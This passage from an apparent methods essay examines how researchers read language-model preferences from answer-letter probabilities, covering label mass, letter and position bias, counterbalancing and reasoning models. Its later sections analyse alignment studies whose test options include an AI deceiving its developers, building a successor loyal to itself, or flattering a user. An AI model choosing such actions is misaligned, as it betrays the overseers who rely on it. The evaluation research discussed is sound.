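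The log-probability of "True" alone distinguished the models' right answers from their wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.503). Rescaling "True" against "False" at the same position raised the AUC to 0.660, and it reached 0.860 on trivia questions. Both words were very unlikely, but their relative probabilities still reflected whether the answer was right. In the reading forecast, rescaling at the original position had produced no such signal.

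Guo and colleagues could separate these cases because they knew which answers were correct. A test of taste or attitudes usually has no answer key, so when label mass is low, the tester can't tell whether the log-odds reflect a preference the model would express in another format. One way to find out is to supply the start of the reply and repeat the test. This changes the question slightly, so the tester should report the opening phrase as part of the prompt.

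Label mass can also be high when the first token cannot distinguish the answers. Guo and colleagues examined G-Eval, a text-grading prompt that ended without a space before the score. Adding a space to the start of each permitted score raised the label mass in Qwen3-4B from 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five scores then began with the same space token, so their first-token probabilities were identical. Before using label mass, a tester has to check that each answer begins with a different token in the actual prompt.

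### Finding the label's probability

A label can correspond to several tokens, because many vocabularies have separate entries for "A" with a space before it, "A" without one and lower-case "a". Buchanan and Foster ignore case and surrounding spaces and add up the probabilities of all matching tokens, of which Llama 3.1 8B has seven for A and eight for B. This avoids missing an answer because of its spacing, but it also counts the ordinary word "a". Guo and colleagues, by contrast, did not count "A" as an answer letter when a Llama 3 model used it to open a remark such as "A clever question!".

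The space before the answer matters even when the answer is a single letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares prompts that end with the space to prompts that leave it to form one token with the letter. It reports that this difference changed accuracy by up to 11% and altered the ranking of models.

Numerical error also limits how precisely log-odds can be measured. Mohammadi calculated them in two ways that should give the same result, by reading the two labels from the full distribution and by blocking every other token. The results agreed to within a millionth in three models but differed by as much as 0.31 in Qwen 3.8 27B. Changing the other prompts in the same batch could also shift that model's log-odds by up to 0.25, and its architecture did not allow the setting that prevents this in the other models.

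A discrepancy of 0.31 matters most when the two answers are about equally likely. It can raise a probability from 0.500 to 0.577, but only from 0.990 to 0.993. For this model, a difference of 0.2 between two single readings is therefore not good evidence that a change in wording had any effect. Averaging over many prompts can reveal smaller effects if the numerical errors aren't all in the same direction.

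When a commercial interface lists only the most likely tokens, a missing label's probability is unknown but no higher than that of the last token listed. Treating the missing probability as zero makes the log-odds infinite and the other label's rescaled probability exactly 1. If the list shows A at 0.90, omits B and ends with a token at 0.0002, B has at most 0.0002, so the log-odds of A over B are at least 8.4 and it is safe to conclude that A is strongly favoured. If A instead has 0.004 and the list ends at 0.001, the log-odds could be as low as 1.4. If neither label appears, the list does not show which is more likely.

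Providers also change what their interfaces return. Hu and Levy (2023) note that OpenAI withdrew log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one model two days before a conference accepted their paper, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. In 2026, Bonial, Post and colleagues still obtained answer-token log-probabilities from GPT-4o-mini, but recorded only the chosen option for GPT-5.4 (*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*). A study of a closed model should therefore state what the interface returned and on what date, because other researchers may otherwise be unable to tell whether they can repeat it.

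### Answers that follow reasoning

A reasoning model's final answer depends on the text it has already written. If x is the prompt and r is one possible piece of reasoning, the overall probability of answering A is

p(A | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(A | x, r)

The sum covers every piece of reasoning the model might write, so it has far too many terms to calculate. A tester who lets the model reason once and then reads the probability of A gets p(A | x, r) for that one r. That probability is often close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has usually reached a conclusion by then.

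A model's reasoning might favour A in 80% of runs and B in the other 20%. If A then has a probability of 0.99 in the first group and 0.01 in the second, the model's overall probability of answering A is 0.794, but no single run gives a reading near that value. To estimate it, the tester has to repeat the reasoning many times and average the probabilities. Averaging the log-odds instead and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.94, which overstates the preference for A.

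Reading log-probabilities also loses most of its statistical advantage here. In this example, using the probability of the final letter instead of recording the letter reduces the variance of a single run by only about 6%, because nearly all the variation comes from the reasoning.

The first token of the reasoning does not help much either. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions with each of the 20 most likely first tokens. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about three in ten million, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was nearly the same whichever one it started with. Mathematics problems have correct answers that a solution can reach from many starting points, so an unusual first token might have more influence on a question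 of taste.

### Probabilities of whole sentences

For some kinds of knowledge, a model's written answer is less informative than its probabilities. For example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote those words and ask the model which word is likely to come next. The second method also requires the model to understand the question and report on its own predictions, an additional skill that Hu and Levy call metalinguistic judgment.

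Hu and Levy compared probabilities read directly from six models with the models' answers to three kinds of question. The largest models came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, and the tasks covered word prediction, the plausibility of events and grammar. Direct probabilities generally gave similar or better results, and the answers agreed with them less as the questions moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such questions does not prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge being tested.

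This affects comparisons of model sizes if the questions themselves are harder for small models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes that argument. Its clearest examples of the contrast between questions and direct probabilities are word prediction and grammaticality.

However, better questions can reverse the result in large models. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) used 67,000 pairs of English sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. They scored each model by comparing the sentences' probabilities, by asking it to choose A or B, and by asking separately whether each sentence was acceptable. In the last method, the sentence with the higher rescaled probability of "Yes" counted as the model's choice.

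| Model | Sentence probability | A or B | Yes or No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 79.6% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 82.5% | 76.5% | 84.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.3% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2 57B | 80.4% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2 57B Instruct | 79.7% | 82.5% | 86.8% |

The Yes/No method gave the best result of the three in every model except the Llama 3 base model, where it gave the worst. In two models it slightly exceeded the human accuracy of 88.6%. A constant lean towards "Yes" raises the score of both sentences and doesn't affect which one scores higher, whereas a lean towards A can change the answer to a single A/B question. Ide and colleagues attribute part of the weaker A/B results to letter bias.

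Two details of the set-up may also have hurt the A/B method. The software restricted the models to A or B because many replies in trial runs had contained something else. Like rescaling, this forces an answer from a model that might otherwise have written something different. The researchers also compressed all the models to 4 bits, which in the tests by Abbas and colleagues had damaged letter scoring more than full-text scoring in a small model.

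Sentence probabilities can fail too, if the tester reduces them to a choice. Bonial and colleagues studied adjectives such as "asleep", which English speakers avoid before a noun. People say "the cat that was asleep" rather than "the asleep cat", but accept "the sleeping cat". For two of the models, the researchers compared the surprisal (negative log-probability) of each version and counted the lower one as the model's choice.

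The longer version with "that was" had the lower surprisal on nearly every pair, whichever adjective it contained. Qwen3-32B therefore chose the adjective-before-noun version 0% of the time for both "asleep" words and their ordinary counterparts. With both rates at the floor, the choices could not show whether the model had learned the difference, but the surprisals showed that it had. Moving an "asleep" word in front of the noun raised surprisal by 2.81 nats (units of natural-log probability) more than moving an ordinary adjective there. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 3.07 nats.

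In GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, the answer letter the model picked and the letter with the higher log-probability gave the same results on these adjectives, and nearly the same results on a separate test of word meaning. Letter scoring can therefore match a model's written picks well when the model actually answers with a letter.

### Choosing a rule for the claim

The best evidence that a model has learned a grammatical pattern is the difference between the probabilities it assigns to closely matched sentences, rather than just which sentence is more probable. For instruction-tuned models, Yes/No questions provide a useful second measure. Poor results on A/B questions alone are weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, especially if the model is small.

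Log-odds between answer letters suit a narrow claim about which option a model favours when it has to reply with a letter. The tester should report the label mass with them and read a sample of complete replies. A comparison across model sizes needs both checks for every model, since a prompt that gets a letter from the largest model may not get one from the smallest. If the claim is about what users will read, the tester should score the written replies and count refusals as a separate outcome. For a reasoning model, those replies have to come from repeated runs with the reasoning switched on. Log-probability margins between complete responses can't replace the written replies, because the margins can change while the written behaviour stays the same.

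Even a written letter may not reliably predict how a model behaves in conversation. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, sampled 20 answers to each multiple-choice question and measured how often models picked the one misaligned option, such as flattering a user about a reckless investment. They then removed suspicious examples from UltraChat, a collection of training conversations, and trained models on the rest. In most cases these models picked misaligned options less often, but audits of open-ended conversations found little advantage over training on all the data.

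## When a habit of choosing one letter looks like neutrality

A model's choice of a permitted letter may have little to do with the options. A model has a letter bias if it tends to favour one answer label or position regardless of content. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or asking each question with the options in both orders and combining the results. This stops the bias from favouring either option, but it can also make a model whose answers don't depend on the options look like one that favours them equally based on their content.

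### Census questions and the letter A

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, on subjects such as sex, education, health insurance and income. The models included GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4, and those whose size is public had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. The researchers compared the models' rescaled letter probabilities with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

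People's answers divide very evenly on some of these questions and very unevenly on others. For example, answers to the question about sex are split nearly equally, but most people answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. Base models' answers varied much less in evenness from question to question. How evenly a model spread its probability over the options depended far more on the model than on the question, and larger models spread it more evenly.

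To find out why, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured each model's preference for the letter A. For a question with k options, they defined

A-bias = (average probability of "A" over all orders of the options) − 1/k

Each option is labeled A equally often, so a model that responds only to content has an A-bias of zero. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to choose the same letter throughout. Instruction-tuned models had about as strong a bias as base models.

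The researchers then averaged each option's probability over the orders. After this adjustment, base models of every size gave nearly uniform answers to every question, and the trend with size disappeared. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were still nearer to uniform than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions. This undermines claims about which social groups a model represents, because the models appeared to match whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers.

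Averaging over every option order can produce the same uniform result for different reasons. If a model always answers A, each of the k options gets an average probability of exactly 1/k, whatever the question. The smallest models' letter bias alone would therefore produce a uniform result. Larger base models often spread their probability almost evenly before averaging, which is better evidence that they had no strong tendency on these questions.

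### Letters, positions and a correction

Letter bias can also change exam scores. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. The first-generation Llama 30B answered 53.1% of MMLU questions correctly with the options in their original order. Moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy to 68.2%, while moving every correct answer to D lowered it to 41.2%. The favoured letters differed between models, even within one family.

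The letter A normally labels the first option, so a preference for A could be a preference for the letter or for the first position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters and by removing them. They measured the bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the usual lettering, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so the letters seem to have caused most of the bias. Some other models kept a clear position bias.

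Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that letters generally mattered more than positions. When they replaced the label B with I, small models favoured I over A, which fits their suggestion that models prefer letters that often begin English sentences. With labels such as R, S and N, position mattered more. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more than label in a set of legal questions. The distinction matters little for counterbalancing, because swapping two options changes both the letter and the position of each.

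A measure that pools all questions can miss letter bias. If a model always answers A on half of the questions and B on the rest, in either order of the options, it uses both letters equally often. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) therefore separates how many answers change when the options are reordered from which letter the model favors in those answers.

Zheng and colleagues also proposed PriDe, the correction that Wang, Hu and colleagues later compared with written answers. PriDe assumes that the log-probability of a letter is the sum of a term for the letter, a term for the content behind it and a constant. It estimates the letter term by reordering the options on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, then subtracts that estimate from the log-probabilities on the rest. The more common method, averaging probabilities over the orders, made the models' predictions much flatter.

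### Eighteen dilemmas

Flattening is a particular problem when researchers want to know how firmly a model prefers something. Won, Jang and Kim examine this case in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. They wrote 18 dilemmas without a correct answer, such as a choice between consistency and mercy, and posed them in Korean to nine models from five providers. They sampled 40 single-letter answers per model and dilemma, 20 for each order of the options, rather than using log-probabilities.

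For each dilemma, P is the share of answers that chose one designated option. The extremity index summarises how far these shares are from an even split:

extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

The score is 1 if a model always chooses the same option on each dilemma, and 0 if it chooses both options equally often on every dilemma. Researchers could easily read a low score as neutrality or a lack of commitment.

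On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered B 20 times out of 20 in both orders. B stood for a different option in each order, so P was exactly 0.50. A model that found the options equally good should also score about 0.50. Opus instead showed a position lock, a letter bias so strong that the model gives the same letter when the options are swapped. Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the majority letter was the same in both orders, unless either order produced an even split.

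| Model | Locked dilemmas (of 18) | Extremity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Grok-3 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0.95 |

The share of locked dilemmas and the extremity index have a correlation of −0.986. This is largely built into the definitions, as Won and colleagues point out. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of answers that were A in the two orders. An option that is A in the first order and B in the second has

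P = (a₁ + 1 − a₂) / 2, so 2 × |P − 0.5| = |a₁ − a₂|

On a locked dilemma, a₁ and a₂ are both above 0.5 or both below it, so they differ by less than 0.5, and they hardly differ at all if the model nearly always gives the same letter. An unlocked dilemma can contribute as much as 1. A model with many locked dilemmas therefore has a lower maximum extremity, and the correlation would be strongly negative in almost any set of models that differ in how often they lock.

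Calculating extremity separately for the two kinds of dilemma is more informative. Opus scored 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven, while Sonnet scored 0.09 on its locked dilemmas and 0.87 on the rest. Neither model was indifferent on every dilemma. But the higher figures are not estimates for all 18 dilemmas, because they cover only the ones on which content affected the answer most.

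### How many locks to expect by chance

An indifferent model will sometimes look locked too. With 20 answers in each order and even odds, the majority letter is A with a probability of 0.412, B with the same probability, and neither with a probability of 0.176. The chance of getting the same majority letter in both orders is

2 × 0.412² = 0.339

A model that tossed a coin for every answer would appear locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek appeared locked on all 18, far more than chance would predict, and Opus's 11 are also unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.017). Sonnet's nine could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12), so the paper treats Sonnet as undetermined.

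The majority rule discards useful information because it treats 11 answers out of 20 the same as 20 out of 20. On one dilemma, Opus answered B all 40 times, which a fair coin would do about once in a trillion attempts. The extremity index discards less information than it seems to. Forty coin tosses rarely split exactly evenly, so a model that chose letters at random would have an average extremity of about 0.13. DeepSeek's 0.06 is lower because repeating one letter balances the two options more exactly than choosing letters at random does. Won and colleagues acknowledge that an exact test of the letter counts on each dilemma would be sharper than their rule.

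### The effect of how researchers reach the model

Won and colleagues obtained the results above for Anthropic's models through the company's subscription command-line client, which sends the model additional instructions along with the user's text. They then repeated the test through the provider's programming interface, first without reasoning and then with reasoning at maximum effort. DeepSeek's model returned no answer without reasoning, so it has no result for that condition.

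| Model | Measure | Original client | Programming interface | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Share locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Share locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Share locked | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

For Opus, nearly all of the change in extremity came from leaving the client. Reasoning was off before and after that step, so it can't explain the change. Enabling reasoning then reduced the number of locked dilemmas from seven to four without raising extremity. Even seven is close to what a coin-tossing model would produce, so the further drop to four is weak evidence. If the researchers had counted two even splits as locks, the shares would have been 0.44 and 0.28. In the last condition, Opus could reason on all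 720 prompts but did so on only 127.

Won and colleagues conclude that a low score from the original client was not evidence of neutrality, and the Opus and DeepSeek results support this. They do not make the stronger claim that the reasoning condition reveals the models' true preferences.

The client's instructions are a plausible cause, but the evidence is incomplete. When the researchers added typical agent instructions to the programming interface, Opus's P changed by an average of 0.17 and Sonnet's by 0.13. The instructions also eliminated Opus's refusals to choose, which had made up 85 of 720 answers in the same run without them. But they did not reproduce the answers Opus gave through the client.

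Refusals can even create an apparent lock. An early version of the scoring software counted any A or B in a reply as an answer. On one dilemma, it took letters from 26 replies in which Haiku had hedged or declined to choose, which made the dilemma look locked. When the researchers counted only replies that began with A or B, the lock disappeared.

An appendix reports on four Anthropic models tested together with reasoning enabled, including the newer Claude Opus 5. Each was locked on three or four dilemmas. Won and colleagues conclude that the lock persists in later models, although all four results are below the chance floor of 0.339. But that floor applies to a model that is indifferent on every dilemma, and these models were not. Opus 5 had an extremity of 0.83, so it could have been wholly indifferent on only about three dilemmas, and chance would lock about one of those. Its three locked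 dilemmas are therefore weak evidence of some remaining letter bias, but too few to establish it.

In a separate English-language test, Opus 5 was position-locked on at most one dilemma at every reasoning-effort setting. At the two lowest settings it never reasoned, and its extremity was still about 0.95. A model can therefore avoid position lock without reasoning.

A model's bias also depends on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured position bias in models that choose the better of two summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was locked on all 18 dilemmas in its original client, had almost no position bias as a judge. Haiku, which was locked on only one dilemma, had a strong bias towards the second summary. It chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of the 908 comparisons that the paper classed as biased for it. A bias measured on one task and through one client is therefore a poor predictor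 of the same model's bias on other tasks or through other clients.

### Disagreements that survive

Some comparisons between models remain informative despite position lock. If one model chooses mercy on most answers and another chooses consistency, they disagree in direction. A fully locked model has P = 0.5 on every dilemma, so it can't produce such a disagreement. To exclude differences that might be sampling noise, Won and colleagues counted a disagreement only if both models' P values were more than 0.1 from 0.5.

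There were 136 such disagreements across the 36 pairs of models. When the researchers raised the required distance to 0.16, which matches the sampling error of 40 answers, 113 remained. GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 disagreed on ten of the 18 dilemmas under the 0.1 rule. Between Grok-3 and five of the other models, disagreements in direction accounted for 73–88% of the total difference in P. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 18 dilemmas. For example, the 95% interval for Grok-3 and Fable 5 runs from 38% to 92%.

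Apparent disagreements within Anthropic's family were less robust. Opus and Sonnet fell on opposite sides of 0.5 on seven dilemmas, but only two of these met the 0.1 rule. DeepSeek never differed in direction from any other model, but this reflects its habit of choosing one letter and is not evidence that it agreed with them.

Differences in strength are much harder to interpret. If one model has P = 0.95 and another has P = 0.60 on the same dilemma, both lean the same way, but the second may have a weaker preference or a stronger letter bias. When the bias is strong, sampled answers are often not enough to tell these explanations apart.

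### What log-probabilities add

Log-probabilities can separate preference from letter bias if the two add together. Let u be a model's preference for an option, in log-odds, and let b be its bias towards the letter A. When the option is labelled A, its log-odds are u + b, and when it is labelled B, they are u − b. The two readings give both unknowns:

u = (z₁ + z₂) / 2 and b = (z₁ − z₂) / 2

where z₁ and z₂ are the option's log-odds in the two orders. Averaging the log-odds removes the bias, whereas averaging the probabilities does not recover the strength of the preference, as the following invented readings show.

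| Preference u | Bias b | Probability, first order | Probability, second order | Average of the probabilities | Probability from average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.998 | 0.018 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.9997 | 0.119 | 0.56 | 0.95 |

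With u = 1 and b = 5, the probabilities average to 0.51, which looks like indifference. The bias pushes one probability close to 1 and the other close to 0, so their average is close to 0.5. The log-odds are 6 and −4, which average to 1, equivalent to a probability of 0.73.

Averaging probabilities does preserve the direction of the preference. If σ(x) is the probability that corresponds to log-odds of x, the average probability differs from one half by

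[σ(b + u) − σ(b − u)] / 2

This deviation has the same sign as u, however large b is. Disagreements in direction can therefore remain after counterbalancing, while differences in strength are compressed. But a strong bias makes the deviation so small that detecting it may take a very large sample.

Twenty answers in each order would usually not be enough to show that the model with u = 1 and b = 5 has a preference. In about two thirds of such tests, the model would choose the option in all 20 answers in the first order and in none in the second. A model with the same bias and no preference would usually give the same result. One log-probability reading in each order is enough to distinguish the two models.

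According to *GYROval* (2026), swapping the options is the only practical remedy when a commercial model returns only text. The tester can still report how often the model chose each letter in each order, which a single averaged score does not show.

Several existing methods use the same addition. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use it for models that judge pairs of responses and trace the formula to a 1977 model of order effects in comparisons. They warn that rankings fitted to order-averaged probabilities generally use the wrong statistical model. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* describes a rule that multiplies each option's probabilities from the two orders and picks the option with the larger product. With two options, this selects the one with positive average log-odds. PriDe's letter term also reduces to b for a question it tests in both orders.

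An evaluator can even estimate b without swapping any pair. Suppose a judge compares X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, and the first response in each pair is labelled A. If every response has a fixed value, adding the three log-odds cancels the preferences and leaves 3b. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) estimates a single bias from a model's average probability over many comparisons, which avoids a second run for each pair. PriDe similarly applies one estimate to all the questions it has not reordered. These shortcuts work only if the bias is constant across questions, whereas averaging both orders requires it to be constant only within each question.

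### When the bias does not simply add

Even that weaker requirement can fail, because swapping the options changes the text the model reads. Suppose the bias towards A is 5 in one order and 3 in the other, and the model has no preference. One option then has log-odds of 5 and −3, which average to 1 and give a probability of 0.73, even though the model doesn't favour it. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.52, much closer to the correct value of 0.5. Averaging log-odds is therefore more sensitive than averaging probabilities, both to real preferences and to errors in the assumption.

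Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option within a menu can change the value a model attaches to it, which suggests that assuming a constant bias is too simple in some cases. They also note that this instability shows up in choices only when the model is nearly indifferent between the options. This is compatible with a constant bias b, since adding b can reverse a choice only when the preference is weaker than b.

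A model might instead give A 90% of its probability regardless of content and divide the remaining 10% according to a preference of 0.80 for one option. That option would then have a probability of 0.98 when labelled A and 0.08 when labelled B. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.67, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.53, so both methods underestimate the preference. The correct calculation would subtract the fixed 90% from A's probability before rescaling. However, one measurement under each labelling fits this account and the additive one equally well, so the two measurements can't distinguish between them.

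Small errors also matter more when the bias is strong, because u is then half the sum of two large numbers with opposite signs. If both readings in the example with u = 1 and b = 5 were wrong in the same direction by 0.31, the largest numerical discrepancy Mohammadi found, the corrected probability could be as low as 0.67 or as high as 0.79.

Researchers also dispute whether a model should count as indifferent if its choice depends on the order of the options. A value of u near zero supports calling the model indifferent only if the additive assumption holds. A counterbalanced probability near one half supports it only after the tester has ruled out position lock, in which the model picks the same letter regardless of which option it labels.

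## Small models near chance: the alignment pretraining experiment

A score near 50% is hard to interpret in one model and harder to compare across models with different training, because a change in the score may reflect a new disposition or a better grasp of the question. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used such scores in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether text about AI systems affects how a language model behaves. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varied only the text about AI, and asked each model to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers.

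### Four models and 4,174 scenarios

The baseline model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. For a filtered model, the researchers used a keyword list to remove documents about AI, about 9% of the web text, and replaced them with other documents. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

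Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published texts on AI safety, 2,671 of them from articles, essays and podcast transcripts and 1,503 from a textbook. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the article-based scenarios, with roughly 2,800 documents per question for each kind of behaviour. None covered the textbook questions, which therefore test whether an effect extends to new scenarios. Every question appeared in four wordings, each with the options in both orders, for a total of eight prompts.

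The prompts for base models end with "Answer: (", so the next token should be A or B. For a separate personality test, Tice and colleagues state in an appendix that they counted the letter with the highest log-probability as the answer. They don't state a rule as directly for the scenario test, but they report how often a model "selects" the misaligned action, which suggests that they used the same rule. They evidently had the probabilities too, because a chart of letter bias plots the probability on the first option.

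The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. All four models received the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies.

| Text about AI | Articles, base model | Textbook, base model | Articles, post-trained | Textbook, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
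| Misalignment added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Alignment added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The model with added alignment text still had the lowest rate after post-training, although its rate rose slightly. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to safety examples that dealt with misuse by people rather than with deception or power-seeking by AI. The rate for the model with added misalignment text fell below the rates for both the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

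### Two ways to reach 45%

Because both orders count equally, a model whose answers don't depend on the content of the options scores 50%. The unfiltered base model scores only five points lower on the article questions, and very different patterns of answers could produce that score.

Suppose a model's log-odds for the misaligned option are normally distributed across questions. Under the preferred-label rule, the model scores 45% if their mean is 0.126 standard deviations below zero, however large the standard deviation is. If the standard deviation is 0.2, about 95% of the model's probabilities for the misaligned option lie between 0.40 and 0.59, so the two options get similar probabilities on nearly every question. If it is 6, the model strongly favors one option on most questions, giving it a probability above 0.9 on about 72% of them.

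Averaging probabilities instead would leave the same ambiguity, since a model that assigns 0.45 on every question has the same mean as one that assigns 1 on 45% of questions and 0 on the rest. Position lock on some questions could also pull the score towards 50%. For most prompts, the models chose the first option 40–60% of the time, and the unfiltered model had the largest letter bias.

These patterns have different implications for safety. If the unfiltered model was indifferent, the alignment documents gave it a preference. If its choices were firm, it had already acquired misaligned dispositions on many questions, and the documents replaced most of them. Only data on individual questions can distinguish the two. Tice and colleagues released their models and questions, so other researchers can examine the log-odds and check whether a model chooses the same action in all eight prompts.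 A model that chose randomly and independently each time would do so on fewer than 1% of questions, while one with firm preferences would do so on most.

A score near 45% is hard to interpret. Llama 2 7B, one of the comparison models, chose the misaligned action on 44% of the article questions when the prompt contained only answering instructions, but on 19% when a system prompt described it as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The model could evidently tell many of the options apart, even though its first score looked like guessing. The same system prompt lowered the post-trained unfiltered model's score by only about one point, which leaves that score as ambiguous as before.

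A simple model of guessing makes the problem more precise. Let u be the share of questions on which a model understands the options well enough to choose by content, and let q be the share of those on which it picks the misaligned action. If it guesses on the rest, then

score = u × q + (1 − u) / 2

With q fixed at 9%, a model that understands 12% of the questions scores 45%, one that understands 46% scores 31%, and one that understands all of them scores 9%. Differences in comprehension alone could therefore reproduce three of the four article scores.

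That explanation fits the filtered model poorly. It was trained on less text about AI and should have been worse at interpreting these scenarios, yet its score was further from 50% than the unfiltered model's. On the personality test, the filtered model did score closer to chance on undesirable traits such as psychopathy, and Tice and colleagues suspect that it had not properly learned how an AI system should behave. The filtered model's lower scenario scores are still some evidence that ordinary web text about AI moves answers towards misalignment.

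### What a score of 9% can show

The 9% score is much easier to interpret because letter bias alone can't produce it. The model with added alignment text must have responded to something in the options. Its size, prompts and multiple-choice training matched the unfiltered model's, so they can't explain the difference between the two models' scores. The 6% score on the textbook questions also rules out simple recall of scenarios from the synthetic documents.

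Scores well above 50% are equally informative. When the researchers added the misalignment documents only during midtraining, the base model chose the misaligned action on 67% of the article questions. When they added them in a final stage of one billion tokens, it did so on 74% of the article questions and 68% of the textbook questions. A model that only guesses would not score this high. These results are therefore better evidence than the rise from 45% to 51% that text about misaligned AI can make answers worse. There was no similar rise on the textbook questions in that earlier comparison.

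A model could still have responded to the wording of the options rather than the ethics of the scenario. In many of the published examples, the aligned option ends with a concession such as "even though this means", and the misaligned one ends with a justification that starts with "since". Because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, a preference for one style would carry over from the article questions to the textbook questions. Scoring the options without their scenarios would show how much the wording contributes.

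Tice and colleagues also checked the questions with GPT-5.2. It chose misaligned actions less than 1% of the time when acting as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. A much stronger model can therefore identify the misaligned option, but this doesn't establish that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can.

Scores of 9% and 6% leave little room for further improvement. Adding the alignment documents only in the final billion tokens, instead of throughout training, gave a base-model score of 0.9% on the article questions. That is 8 points below 9.2%, a much smaller change than the earlier drop of 36 points, from 44.7% to 9.2%. But it divides the odds of a misaligned choice by 11, while the earlier drop divides them by 8.

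The floor also affects the paper's conclusion that filtering adds little once a model has seen the alignment documents. On the article questions, filtering lowered the score by 14 points without those documents and by 5 points with them. It cut the odds by a factor of 1.8 without them and 2.3 with them, so the benefit did not shrink on that scale. On the textbook questions, the benefit shrank on both scales, with the factor falling from 2.4 to 1.5. The evidence that filtering becomes redundant is therefore mixed for base models, although the difference between filtered and unfiltered versions largely disappeared after post-training.

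### What the error bars leave out

The error bars, mostly one or two points, are standard errors across the eight prompts. They show how much the score depends on wording and option order, but not how much it would change with another set of questions or another training run.

If the 2,671 questions were independent, a score of 45% would have a standard error of about one point from the choice of questions. But many questions come from the same document, so they are not independent. The 1,503 textbook questions come from only ten chapters. If answers within a chapter had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error of a 40% score would grow from 1.3 to about 5 points. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this error. The difference between 40% and 6% is too large to be due to the choice of questions, but a three-point difference on the textbook questions could be due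 to it.

Tice and colleagues trained each model once because of the cost, and they cite research that found training fairly stable across random seeds, the arbitrary starting values of a run. Small models can be less stable when they have to learn an answer format. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers reset the last layer of a small model with 80 different seeds and trained every copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. Some copies relearned the multiple-choice task and others failed. Larger models relearned it reliably. The four alignment models are unlikely to have failed completely in this way, because they scored 51–53% on MMLU after post-training.

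### A billion tokens of multiple-choice questions

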